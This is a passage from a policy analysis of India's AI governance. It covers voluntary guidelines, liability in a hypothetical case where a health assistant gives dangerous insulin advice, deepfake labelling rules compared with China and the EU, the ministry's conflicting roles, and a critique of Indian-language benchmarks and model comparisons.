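A developer that ignores the voluntary items breaks no law, because the Guidelines create no new offences or penalties, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The committee relies instead on reputation, pressure from competitors, parliamentary hearings, and rewards such as government certificates. It also suggested that MeitY could publish a compliance schedule within 9 to 12 months, but by the end of that period the minister was talking about a law instead.

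A commentary in Tech Policy Press calls the document "conspicuously light on accountability and liability questions". That is fair, and the document is inconsistent even about complaints. Its recommendations would "mandate" complaint mechanisms, but its guidance to industry only says companies should have them. Another commentary there objects that the Guidelines don't specify who would hear a complaint or what remedy a person could expect.

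The government could give the voluntary items some force without a new law. Amlan Mohanty, who sat on the drafting committee, earlier suggested making such codes a condition of public contracts and of funding from the IndiaAI Mission (Mohanty). The mission already pays its developers at milestones, so it could withhold a payment until a developer published its test results. These conditions would cover the twelve selected teams and anyone selling to the government, but not a foreign company that sells only to private customers.

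### One wrong answer and four organisations

An invented case shows how the rules would work. A company in Bengaluru trains a general language model and publishes it under an open licence. A company in Hyderabad tunes it for health advice, and a state's health department offers it as a free assistant on a messaging platform. A man with type 1 diabetes has been vomiting. He asks in Telugu whether to skip his insulin, since he isn't eating, and the assistant tells him to stop taking it until he feels better. Stopping insulin can kill a person with type 1 diabetes within days. He follows the advice and ends up in intensive care.

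| Organisation | What the Guidelines ask | Law that could apply | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A report on risks in India | Consumer law, if it advertised the model as reliable for medical use | Whether it owes anything to a patient it never dealt with |
| Health company | The same, with extra safeguards for a risky use | Consumer law and negligence | How far it may trust the base model |
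| State department | A complaint channel and human oversight | Negligence | How far it may trust its supplier's tests |
| Messaging platform | A complaint channel | The Information Technology Act | Little, if it only delivered the message |

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects a company from liability for other people's content if the company doesn't start the transmission, choose who receives it or change the content. A platform that merely delivered the department's message would probably qualify. The organisations that provide the assistant probably wouldn't, because the committee thought this protection would not extend to many systems that generate content. Losing the protection only removes a defence, so the patient would still have to prove that someone was negligent or broke another law.

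The Act dates from 2000 and has no category for a model developer or a deployer. Its broad term "intermediary" covers telephone companies, search engines and cyber cafés. The committee asked for an amendment to define the new roles and their duties.

The health company is closest to the mistake, since it chose the medical examples and sold the result for use with patients. The Guidelines point to ethical guidance from the Indian Council of Medical Research, which calls for bias audits, human oversight and a clear division of responsibility between developers and health care providers. But no doctor or hospital took part in this conversation, so only a government department could be the provider.

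The patient probably can't use consumer law against that department. The Consumer Protection Act excludes free services, and most of the public services that Jain and Thakur hope Indian models will improve are free. He could sue for negligence, but he would need to show what went wrong. The base model may have learned something false about insulin. The health company's examples may not have covered vomiting, or the department may have instructed the assistant to keep its answers short and discourage hospital visits. The organisations he would be suing hold all the evidence, and each can blame another.

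The committee also proposed a national database where organisations could report AI incidents without fear of penalties. A report from this department could warn other states about insulin questions. But DT Next's *A roadmap to balance AI progress with accountability* notes that the Guidelines don't mention an authority with the power to investigate such reports.

The simplest remedy would be to make the deployer compensate the injured person first, and let it recover the money from its suppliers under their contracts. The department decided to offer medical advice, and it could have had doctors test the service in Telugu or sent every question about insulin to a nurse. The objection is that a deployer can't judge a base model it knows nothing about. For the remedy to be fair, the developer would also have to tell the companies further down the chain what the model is bad at.

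### What European law would add

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to do this and to keep technical documentation. Jain and Thakur note that neither duty applies to models under a "free and open-source licence" unless they pose a systemic risk.

The white paper's summary of Article 53 is right about these two duties but leaves out some of the rest, which makes the exemption seem broader than it is. Under the text the EU adopted in 2024, the exemption also requires the developer to publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. Open-source providers still need a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of their training content.

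Article 53 would still have done little for the patient. The Bengaluru company published its model under an open licence, which would have exempted it from any duty to send the health company documentation. The exemption would also cover Sarvam-105B, which has an Apache 2.0 licence. Param2 would probably not qualify, because its licence forbids commercial use.

The limit on the exemption would not apply to Sarvam's model either. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk when its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and pretraining Sarvam-105B took an estimated 7.4 × 10²³, about 7% of that. BharatGen's promised trillion-parameter model could exceed that threshold. If it used a tenth of its parameters for each token and trained on 22 trillion tokens, its training would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

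If India copied the European rule word for word, it would exempt the open models that its own programme encourages. The exemption exists because anyone can examine an open model, but a small health company may not have the staff to do so. Instead of exempting open developers, India could ask them only for a few pages on which languages and subjects they tested, what failed and which uses they advise against. Most serious developers already know these things, so writing them down would take little work.

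### The labelling rules that were already in force

Jain and Thakur describe India's rules on labelling synthetic content as a proposed amendment, but MeitY had already notified the final version on 10 February 2026. It took effect on 20 February, about three weeks before the white paper came out. The paper's references for the Chinese and European labelling rules list an access date of 9 February, so Jain and Thakur may have finished this part the day before the notification and not updated it.

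The October 2025 draft defined synthetically generated information, required it to carry clear, prominent labels and permanent metadata (information stored inside a file), and barred anyone from removing or hiding the labels. The largest social media platforms would have to ask users whether their uploads were synthetic and take reasonable technical steps to check the answers.

The final rules keep the main elements, including the user declarations and the checks, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2026). But they are narrower in several ways:

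- They cover only audio, visual and audio-visual content, as Business Today (2026) reported. The draft in the white paper has no such limit.
- They leave out routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).
- Platforms have to embed metadata only where it is technically possible, according to Open Magazine's *Centre Notifies Strict Guidelines to Counter AI Misinformation and Deepfakes* (2026).
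- A visual label has to be prominent, but the rules set no minimum size. The draft would have made it cover at least a tenth of the display.

In other respects, the final rules go further than the white paper's account. They require labels on permitted synthetic content and forbid services from letting their tools generate prohibited kinds. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells (2026), describes wider duties to detect, block and label such content proactively. Platforms must also now remove material within 3 hours of an order from a court or the government, down from 36, and have 2 hours to remove sexual or morphed images, down from 24, according to an unofficial copy of the ministry's FAQ (MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*).

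A user might generate a fake video in which a district official announces that a dam has burst. The service should refuse if the video is of a prohibited kind, and label it otherwise. If the user cuts off the label and uploads the video to a large social platform, the platform has to ask the user whether it is synthetic. If the user lies and the platform's checks miss the video, an official can order its removal. The platform then has three hours to remove it, and thousands of people may have left their homes by then.

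The duties apply to services, so they don't cover a model that runs on someone's own computer. A person who downloads an open-weight video model can generate the dam video without a label, and the rules have no effect until they upload it. This drawback of publishing open-weight models is hard to avoid because a user who controls the software can usually disable whatever the developer built into it.

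The insulin case also falls outside these rules, since the answer was text. If the assistant had read it aloud in a synthetic voice, the rules might have required a label. The patient would then have known that a machine was speaking, but not that the advice was wrong.

### The comparison with China and the EU

Jain and Thakur write that China requires two kinds of label, one that people can see or hear and another hidden in the file's metadata. Platforms that detect the hidden label, or other signs of AI, must add a visible one. Their description matches China's labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025.

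The White Paper claims that India adds a "unique procedural layer" by having the largest platforms check what users declare, but this layer is not unique. The Chinese measures also require users to declare synthetic content and platforms to provide a way of doing so. Platforms mark content as AI-generated if its metadata contains a hidden label, as possibly generated if they find no label but the user declares it synthetic, and as suspected if they find only other traces of generation. India puts more weight on getting a declaration from every user and checking it, but both countries divide the work of identifying synthetic content between users and platforms.

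China's grades of certainty are worth copying. Detection tools make mistakes, so a platform that must either label a video as synthetic or leave it alone will sometimes mislabel real footage. A genuine recording of police violence would be much less persuasive with a "synthetic" label. With a "suspected" label, viewers would at least know that the platform isn't sure.

The white paper's account of Europe is also incomplete. Jain and Thakur describe Article 50 of the AI Act as a "purely technical" mandate for machine-readable marks. As adopted in 2024, the article also requires deployers to disclose deepfakes and providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The marks must cover text as well as images and sound. India's final rules are therefore weaker on text than those of either place the white paper compares India with.

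India may tighten its rules again. The Pioneer reported in July 2026 that the government had proposed labels that stay visible throughout a video. A continuous label is harder to cut out than one that appears only for the first few seconds.

### From guidelines to a planned law

The government's view that it needed no AI law lasted about eight months. On 3 July 2026, S. Krishnan of MeitY said "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister, had already said in June that a new legal framework might be necessary because the existing law long predated the recent growth of AI.

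Krishnan gave part of the reason later that month. He said the United States had been the loudest opponent of regulating AI and was now regulating access to certain frontier models, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He wanted guardrails that AI platforms must follow but that would not stifle innovation, and he warned that designing them would take time.

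On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. It would concentrate on safety and deepfakes and combine law with technical measures. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that he also said industry would have to take primary responsibility for tackling the risks. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the paper as the foundation of India's future regulatory framework. On 23 October Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

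The paper did not come out that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to progress in the most advanced models. The newspaper linked the timing to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

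A short delay to consider such news is reasonable, but the pace of AI is a poor reason for a long one. The questions in the insulin case don't depend on how capable the newest model is. Parliament could define developers and deployers, decide who compensates an injured user and require companies to keep records. These rules would still make sense for a model ten times as powerful. Rules for the most dangerous abilities, such as breaking encryption, will need frequent revision, so the government could leave their details to regulations, which are quicker to change than a statute.

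Vaishnaw's remark about industry also leaves out public bodies that deploy models, like the one in the insulin case. Jain and Thakur expect government departments to use Indian models widely, so a law that focused on companies would miss some of the services that poor and rural Indians are most likely to use.

### The ministry as promoter, investor and regulator

MeitY would probably draft the law, but it funds the twelve selected developers, in some cases partly in return for shares. The Guidelines also make the ministry responsible for both promoting AI and providing regulatory guidance. Fining one of these developers, or ordering it to withdraw a model, could reduce the value of the government's shares and embarrass officials who had praised the model at its launch.

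People involved in the funding also helped write the guidance. The Guidelines list eleven members of the drafting committee, five of whom worked for MeitY or IndiaAI, including Abhishek Singh, who ran the mission. Their knowledge was useful. An academic chaired the committee and a law firm partner was also a member, but nobody on it represented patients, consumers or workers.

The bodies created since then are closer to the ministry than the committee had planned. The committee had suggested that the Principal Scientific Adviser chair the group coordinating AI policy across the government. When the government set up that group in April 2026, it added "Economic" to the name and made Vaishnaw, the minister who promotes Indian models, its chair (PTI's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*). The Principal Scientific Adviser is an ordinary member, according to the privacy professionals'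 association IAPP. The ministry's Secretary, its top civil servant, chairs the expert committee that advises the group, according to Digital Watch's *India forms expert committee to support AI governance framework*.

None of this shows that MeitY has treated an Indian developer leniently, and other parts of the state limit its influence. The Reserve Bank of India supervises how banks use AI, and the securities regulator supervises its use in trading. Neither runs the IndiaAI Mission. Courts can hear claims regardless of the ministry's view of a company. The risk of leniency is greatest where no strong sector regulator exists, and for decisions about base models, which belong to no single sector.

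India faced a similar conflict in the 1990s, when the government ran telephone services while opening the market to private competitors. In 1997 it set up a separate telecoms regulator. An AI law could likewise assign investigations and penalties to a body that doesn't fund developers, hold shares in them or report to the minister who does. The IndiaAI Safety Institute could supply the technical staff, but it is now part of the mission and would have to leave first.

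A new regulator would take years to build. In the meantime, MeitY could publish its shareholdings and keep the officials who manage them out of decisions about those companies. It could also have outside examiners run the same safety tests on Indian and foreign models and publish all the results.

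## Benchmarks and how Indian models compare

Outside examiners need suitable tests to compare Indian and foreign models fairly. Jain and Thakur want Indian benchmarks so that regulators can set minimum standards and departments can compare suppliers. They also want tests of what global benchmarks tend to leave out, such as regional dialects and Indian languages typed in Roman letters.

India already has some systems for testing models. Developers can submit models and test sets to ULCA, part of the government's Bhashini language programme, and groups linked to Bhashini are building leaderboards for translation and speech. The Bureau of Indian Standards is working with companies and universities on testing protocols. But Jain and Thakur don't say who would choose the tests for a general language model. An official would first have to sort through their list of candidates, which includes Patram,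 a BharatGen model, under computer vision benchmarks. Some of the tests come from companies that also build models. Soket AI, for example, made one for speech that mixes Hindi and English. A model builder can design a good test, but someone else should also use it to score the builder's model.

Three benchmarks on the list are especially relevant to public services. MILU tests knowledge of India, IndicGenBench tests writing and translation, and Indic-Bias tests for prejudice.

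### MILU: Indian exam questions

*MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) contains 79,617 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as state history, festivals, law and science, mostly taken from past papers of Indian competitive exams. One is about how much a government scheme pays small farmers, and another is about the vibrations of a sitar. Verma and colleagues count 41 subjects and 11 languages, one of which is English, though Jain and Thakur describe the test as covering 42 subjects in 11 Indian languages.

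Verma and colleagues wanted at least 100 questions on each subject in each language. Where they had too few, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to translate questions from the English set. These translations make up 25% of the benchmark. The share is 83% for Punjabi, 78% for Malayalam and 69% for Odia, but less than 1% for Hindi. The English originals are also about India, so a Punjabi score still reflects knowledge of the country, but it is a much weaker measure of familiarity with Punjab's own exams or how people there write.

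For models they could run themselves, the researchers calculated how probable the model considered each possible answer. If *x* is the question and the answer *a* consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, its score is

log P(a | x) = Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁).

The answer with the highest score is taken as the model's choice. With four options, random guessing gets about 25% right. The method can work against long answers, because each extra token can only lower the total score. Token probabilities aren't available for closed models, so the researchers had those models write out their choice instead. They also gave most open models five solved examples and the closed models none, so small differences between open and closed models mean little.

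GPT-4o scored highest in 2024, with 74.7%. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B scored 64.4%, and a model from the Indian company Krutrim scored 42.3%. Most of the models adapted to a single Indian language scored close to chance. One of them, Project Indus, scored 25.2% in Hindi. Adapting Llama 2 to an Indian language raised its score by 3.2 percentage points at best and sometimes lowered it.

These results partly support the white paper's complaint about foreign models. GPT-4o scored 81.8% in English but averaged 74.0% across the ten Indian languages, with 70.1% in Odia. Small models dropped much more. Google's Gemma-2-2B fell from 50.9% in English to an average of 29.5% in the Indian languages, only a little above chance. However, the Indian models available at the time were not a better choice.

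By 2026 the scores had changed a great deal. Sarvam AI published MILU results for Sarvam-30B and seven foreign open-weight models of roughly similar size:

| Model | Developer's country | MILU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | China | 82.6 |
| Sarvam-30B | India | 76.8 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | China | 75.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | United States | 73.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | United States | 69.9 |
| Gemma 27B | United States | 69.2 |
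| Mistral Small 3.2 | France | 67.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | United States | 64.8 |

Sarvam has made striking progress since 2024, when its two-billion-parameter models scored about 30%. But by Sarvam's own figures, a Chinese model that anyone can download is nearly six points ahead on MILU, an Indian test. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Sarvam's launch post that both of its new models achieve "state-of-the-art results on Indian language benchmarks". The post's comparison table includes most of the same tests but leaves out MILU.

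The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for Sarvam-30B is about 0.15 points if Sarvam used the whole benchmark. A more serious worry is that the models may have seen the questions before. Verma and colleagues took the questions from public websites that also give the answers, and they released the benchmark openly. They don't discuss this risk among their limitations. A government that used MILU to choose a supplier would need to add new questions and keep them secret.

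The 2026 results cover only ten Indian languages, all with many millions of speakers. For those languages, the results are evidence against the white paper's premise that foreign models lack knowledge of India. They don't measure how well a model writes, or whether it works at all in Santali or Bodo.

### IndicGenBench: writing in 29 languages

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *IndicGenBench*, tested whether models could produce text in 29 languages. These include 19 of India's 22 scheduled languages (Dogri, Kashmiri and Sindhi are missing) and others such as Bhojpuri and Marwari. The benchmark has five tasks, though not every task covers every language:

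- summarising an English news article in an Indian language;
- translating sentences between English and an Indian language, in both directions;
- answering a question about a passage when both are in the same Indian language;
- answering an Indian-language question from an English passage, in the language of the question;
- answering the same kind of question in English.

The fourth task is close to what many public services need. For example, a farmer might ask in Maithili about crop insurance rules that exist only in English.

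Professional translators produced most of the material from existing English tests. The same item appears in many languages, so a lower score in Santali than in Hindi suggests that the model is weaker in Santali, not that the questions are harder. The disadvantage is that little of the content is about India. For example, one article to summarise is about a delayed NASA mission to Mars.

For answers to questions, Singh and colleagues measured how many words the model's answer shared with the correct one. If precision *P* is the share of the model's words that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of the correct words that it included, the score is

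F₁ = 2PR/(P + R).

If the correct answer is "Rajiv Gandhi" and the model writes "Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi", its precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/2, for a score of 0.67, so a right answer loses a third of the marks. For translations and summaries, the researchers used a similar score that compares short sequences of letters.

Singh and colleagues, who all worked at Google, found that the largest version of the company's PaLM 2 did best on most tasks. When question and passage were in the same language, it scored 83.7 in English and averaged 69.3 in the Indian languages. For summaries, the corresponding scores were 41.1 and 21.2. Singh and colleagues describe a gap of more than 20 points across all tasks, but their table shows gaps of 9 to 16 points on some of them. In one case, GPT-4 did better with Indian-language questions than with English ones, 46.0 to 37.9. This odd result suggests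 that the score depends partly on how a model words its answers.

The translation results are more useful. From English into the nine languages with the most text online, PaLM 2 scored 56.9, but only 41.9 into the thirteen with the least. For translation into English, the score fell much less, from 68.2 to 62.6. Models could therefore read the smaller languages much better than they could write them. A service built on such a model might understand a question in Santali but reply in poor Santali.

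The models in that study are now old, and a strong 2026 model probably does much better. But the Indian developers have not used IndicGenBench to show that their models write the smaller languages better than foreign models do. Agarwal and Jain list the Indian-language tests that Sarvam, BharatGen and Krutrim report, and IndicGenBench is not among them.

### Indic-Bias: prejudice about Indian groups

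Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *FairI Tales*, created Indic-Bias to test how models treat 85 Indian groups: 24 castes, 12 religions, 30 regional groups and 19 tribes. People from different communities listed stereotypes they knew from their own lives. Five sociologists then removed neutral statements, such as "Sikhs wear turbans". GPT-4o wrote scenarios based on the remaining stereotypes and other topics, and annotators checked about 20,000 of them.

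In the plausibility task, a model reads two versions of an event that differ only in the group named, such as a Hindu man or a Muslim man picking a tourist's pocket, and is asked which is more plausible. In the judgment task, it is asked to choose between two people without any evidence, such as a Gond and a Marathi candidate for a scholarship. The best response in both tasks is to refuse to choose. In the generation task, the model writes advice or a story, and another model checks whether it gives some groups better advice or attaches the expected stereotype to a group.

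The researchers put every pair of groups in a category into each bias scenario. With 24 castes, that makes 24 × 23/2 = 276 pairs. They treated each choice as a match and estimated a strength *s* for each group, so that the probability of the model choosing group *i* over group *j* is

P(i over j) = e^(sᵢ)/(e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ)).

They ranked the groups once for bad events and once for good ones, then subtracted the second rank from the first. A group that ranks 2nd for crimes and failures but 20th for prizes and promotions scores 2 − 20 = −18, a strong negative bias. They compared ranks because a model might choose a well-known group more often in every scenario, good or bad. That group would score near zero.

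Nawale and colleagues tested 14 models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. On average, the models were biased against Dalits, Biharis and people from the North East, and in favour of Brahmins. When asked which group more plausibly fit a scenario about crime, they chose Dalits in nearly 70% of comparisons and Brahmins in less than 35%. They also linked groups with the expected stereotypes more than half the time, compared with a third by chance. Larger models were not safer, and some made these links in up to 79% of cases.

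The design probably exaggerates how often these models would show prejudice in ordinary use, because it pushes them to choose. When the researchers added "none of the above" as an option, the models they tried refused more often. Refusal is also a crude measure of fairness. GPT-4o refused about 90% of the plausibility questions that linked castes to bad events, while Llama's 70-billion-parameter model refused less than 1%. But a welfare department couldn't use a model that refused every question mentioning caste, because eligibility for many Indian scholarships depends on caste. Another weakness is that a Llama model judged the answers in the generation test, including its own, though it agreed with human judges more than 90% of the time on a sample.

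Even so, Indic-Bias is the best evidence for the white paper's concern about foreign models. A small bias in a scholarship or police system could affect thousands of people before anyone noticed. But Nawale and colleagues tested no Indian models, so their results don't support Jain and Thakur's further claim that models with more Indian data will be less biased. The IndiaAI Mission could require its developers to run the benchmark, which is open, before they release their models.

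### Agarwal and Jain's comparison with the frontier

In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain compared Indian models with foreign ones in eight areas, from general reasoning to cybersecurity. They collected scores from technical reports, model descriptions and leaderboards instead of running their own tests, so their comparison depended on what developers chose to publish and how each ran its tests.

The white paper's frontier group consisted of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Models in a second group had 12 to 50 billion active parameters each, and that group's best scores all came from Inkling, made by the American company Thinking Machines Lab. The Indian group consisted of Param2, Krutrim-2 and Sarvam's two models. The table gives the best scores on five tests for which results were reported for both frontier and Indian models.

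| Test | Sarvam-105B | Inkling | Frontier leader | Sarvam-105B's score as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | 87.2 | 94.1 (GPT-5.6) | 84% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 11.2 | 46.0 | 64.7 (Claude Opus 5) | 17% |
| BrowseComp | 49.5 | 77.1 | 91.2 (Kimi K3) | 54% |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.7 | – | 91.6 (Claude Opus 5) | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | 71.7 | – | 82.6 (GPT-5.6) | 87% |

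GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that are hard to answer by searching the web. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields, and "with tools" means the model may search the web or run code. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts by following clues across many web pages. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and LiveCodeBench uses programming problems from recent contests.

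Sarvam-105B is fairly close to the frontier on academic questions and short programs but far behind on long searches. That weakness matters for the AI agents that officials want in critical departments, because an agent has to find information and act on it without help.

The comparison on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is probably unfair. Agarwal and Jain list Sarvam's 11.2 under "with tools", but Sarvam AI labels it only "HLE", although it does mark a mathematics score as tool-assisted. If the model had no tools, its score shouldn't be compared with 64.7. Sarvam's own table gives 14.3 for OpenAI's o4-mini, 12.1 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.6 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 8.5 for China's DeepSeek R1. These models came out in the first half of 2025, so on this test Sarvam-105B was about level with mid-sized or cheaper foreign models released eight to ten months before it. It scored higher than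 all four on BrowseComp.

Size explains part of Inkling's lead. Inkling has about 41 billion active parameters, four times as many as Sarvam-105B, and about 975 billion in total, nine times as many. Agarwal and Jain point out that Param2 falls below the size range they used to define this group, but so does Sarvam-105B, with 10.3 billion active parameters.

Agarwal and Jain make two other mistakes that affect how to read their results. They describe BrowseComp as the only test for which all three groups report scores, but their own table of general models also lists scores from all three for GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. They also write that no published results exist for Indian models in agentic coding, where a model works through a software task in many steps. But Sarvam AI reports 45.0 for its larger model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software. The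 correct, narrower finding is that no Indian model in the survey has a reported score on any of the four newer agentic coding tests they chose.

### Models of Sarvam's own size

A fairer test of Sarvam's engineering is to compare its model with others of similar total size. Sarvam AI gives these figures, which it chose and published itself:

| Test | Sarvam-105B | GLM-4.5-Air | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
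|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 |
| Tau2 | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |

Tau2 tests whether a model can complete tasks, such as changing a booking, while talking to a customer and using the company's software. Sarvam-105B leads on Tau2 but trails two of its rivals on software repairs.

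The differences on GPQA Diamond are too small to rank the models. With 198 questions, a score of 78.7 has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the 95% margin of error is nearly 6 points either way. All four scores fall within that range.

India's first large model trained from scratch is therefore competitive with Chinese and American models of its class from 2025. This is an achievement for a company that had previously released only much smaller models of its own. But customers can also download those foreign models for free, and by August the best of the newer ones was well ahead. Inkling, for example, led Sarvam-105B by nearly 28 points on BrowseComp.

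### Missing scores and the maturity index

Almost all the evidence about funded Indian models comes from Sarvam. Agarwal and Jain found that it is the only one of the twelve developers in the IndiaAI Mission that publishes results across several areas. BharatGen publishes a few results, mostly in Indian languages. Gnani AI reports 37.99% on a test of calling software functions, which is outside the eight areas. Agarwal and Jain could find no standard results from several other developers.

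A missing score doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. The developer may not have finished the model, run the test or wanted to publish the result. The test may also not apply. Avataar's Varya generates videos, for example, while the survey's video tests measure whether a model understands them. Leading developers no longer report scores on MMLU, an older general knowledge test on which Sarvam-105B scored 90.6, because so many strong models now score about 90 that the test barely separates them.

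Agarwal and Jain built a Benchmark Maturity Index to separate the quality of the evidence from the ability of the models. Each area gets 0, 1 or 2 points for each of these:

- standardisation, or how widely frontier developers report the same test;
- participation, or how many of the four frontier models have a score;
- independent verification, or whether anyone besides the developers has run the tests;
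- national coverage, or how many Indian models and organisations report results.

The last of these makes the index partly circular. Agarwal and Jain argue that a lack of Indian scores may reflect poor evaluation, not weak models, but then they lower an area's maturity score because Indian scores are missing. They acknowledge the problem and say that the index measures coverage, not capability. Removing national coverage shows how much difference it makes:

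| Area | Published index | Without national coverage |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 7 of 8 | 5 of 6 |
| Coding | 6 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| Agents and computer use | 5 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| Cybersecurity, images, video and science (each) | 2 of 8 | 2 of 6 |
| Indian languages | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

The order of the areas hardly changes, but the score for Indian languages drops to zero. Agarwal and Jain gave this area no participation score because it has no global benchmark. Both of its published points are for the many results that Indian companies report, and it gets none for shared tests or independent checks. The evidence is weakest in this area, even though Indian models should have their clearest advantage here.

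MILU comes closest to a common standard, since both Sarvam and BharatGen have used it. But Sarvam reports MILU scores for its smaller model, not Sarvam-105B, and BharatGen reported them for Param-1 but used other tests for Param2. According to Agarwal and Jain, a separate test, IndicParam, covers both Sarvam-30B and Param2 in 11 languages with little available text. Some of IndicParam's creators work with BharatGen, so it isn't fully independent.

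Agarwal and Jain suggest that developers who receive public computing support should have to report scores on a fixed set of tests, disclose how they ran the tests, and repeat them when they update a model. Outsiders would run some of the tests. This is a modest demand, since running a finished model on MILU costs far less than training it.

### The claim of 80 per cent

In November 2026, an official told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached "up to 80 per cent" of frontier capacity, but named neither a test nor a model, so the figure cannot be checked. On the scores above, Sarvam-105B exceeds 80% of the frontier leader's score on GPQA Diamond (84%) but falls well below it on BrowseComp (54%) and Humanity's Last Exam (17%), though the last comparison may not be valid.

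None of these percentages measures how much of a frontier model's ability Sarvam-105B has. A model that guesses on GPQA Diamond still gets about 25%, which is more than a quarter of the leader's score. If the calculation counts only points above chance, Sarvam's share falls from 84% to

(78.7 − 25)/(94.1 − 25) = 78%.

Sarvam-105B gets 21.3% of the questions wrong, 3.6 times as many as GPT-5.6, which gets 5.9% wrong. Someone who has to check every answer may care more about this difference than about Sarvam-105B's score being 84% of GPT-5.6's.

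Small differences in per-step accuracy also compound over a long task. If one agent completes each step correctly 95% of the time and another 80%, the weaker agent is 84% as reliable on a single step. On a five-step task where every step must succeed and errors are independent, the stronger agent succeeds 77.4% of the time (0.95⁵) and the weaker one 32.8% (0.8⁵), making the weaker agent only 42% as reliable. This ratio keeps falling as tasks get longer.

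A single percentage is of little use to a department deciding whether to give up foreign models, because it may not show that whole areas lack evidence. For example, the survey found no scores for Indian models on finding weaknesses in a defence network.

### Independent tests and human judges

In an early outside evaluation in April 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Sarvam-105B a score of 18 and Sarvam-30B a score of 12 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Sarvam trained both models from scratch, and both scored higher than its earlier Sarvam-M, which was adapted from a French model and scored 8.

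Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* still lists the larger model but shows no score for it on version 5.0.1 of the index. Each version can use different tests, so April's score of 18 can't be compared with a foreign model's score on the newer version.

Sarvam AI has also updated the model since launch. According to the company's *Sarvam-105B*, its online service now runs on new parameters called Sarvam-105B-1711. Customers didn't have to alter their software, so a ministry using the service could have switched models without noticing. The page still lists the launch scores, including 49.5 on BrowseComp, and gives no new results to show whether the update improved or worsened the model's Tamil or mathematics.

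Exam scores are also a poor guide to whether people like a model's answers. Sarvam AI reports that Sarvam-105B won 90% of comparisons in the company's own Indian-language test. To build the test, the company translated 110 English questions and instructions into 22 languages, each in its native script and in Roman letters, for a total of 4,840 items. They cover everyday chat, science, mathematics and coding. Including romanized text is a strength because most benchmarks leave it out.

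No people judged the answers in this test, although Agarwal and Jain describe it as measuring human preference. Google's Gemini 3 compared the answers with English reference answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length. Gemini may favour writing habits that Indian readers dislike, and it may be a poor judge of Santali or Manipuri. If it is a good judge of them, at least one foreign model works well in those languages, which weakens the case that India needs its own models for them.

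The 90% figure is consistent with the smaller Sarvam model, Sarvam-30B, trailing Qwen by nearly six points on MILU. A model can answer more questions about Indian law correctly and still write stiff Marathi or reply in the wrong script. Together, the results suggest that Sarvam's advantage, if human judges confirm it, is in how its models write rather than in how accurately they answer questions about India.

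People could settle this fairly cheaply. Verma and colleagues mention an earlier project, Pariksha, that collected more than 90,000 human preferences to compare over 25 models in Indian languages. A similar test today could show native speakers two answers to the same question, one from an Indian model and one from a foreign one, without saying which is which. To measure the share of wins to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes about

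1.96² × 0.25/0.05² = 384

independent comparisons. Covering all 22 scheduled languages would take about 8,500 for each pair of models, less than a tenth of what Pariksha collected.
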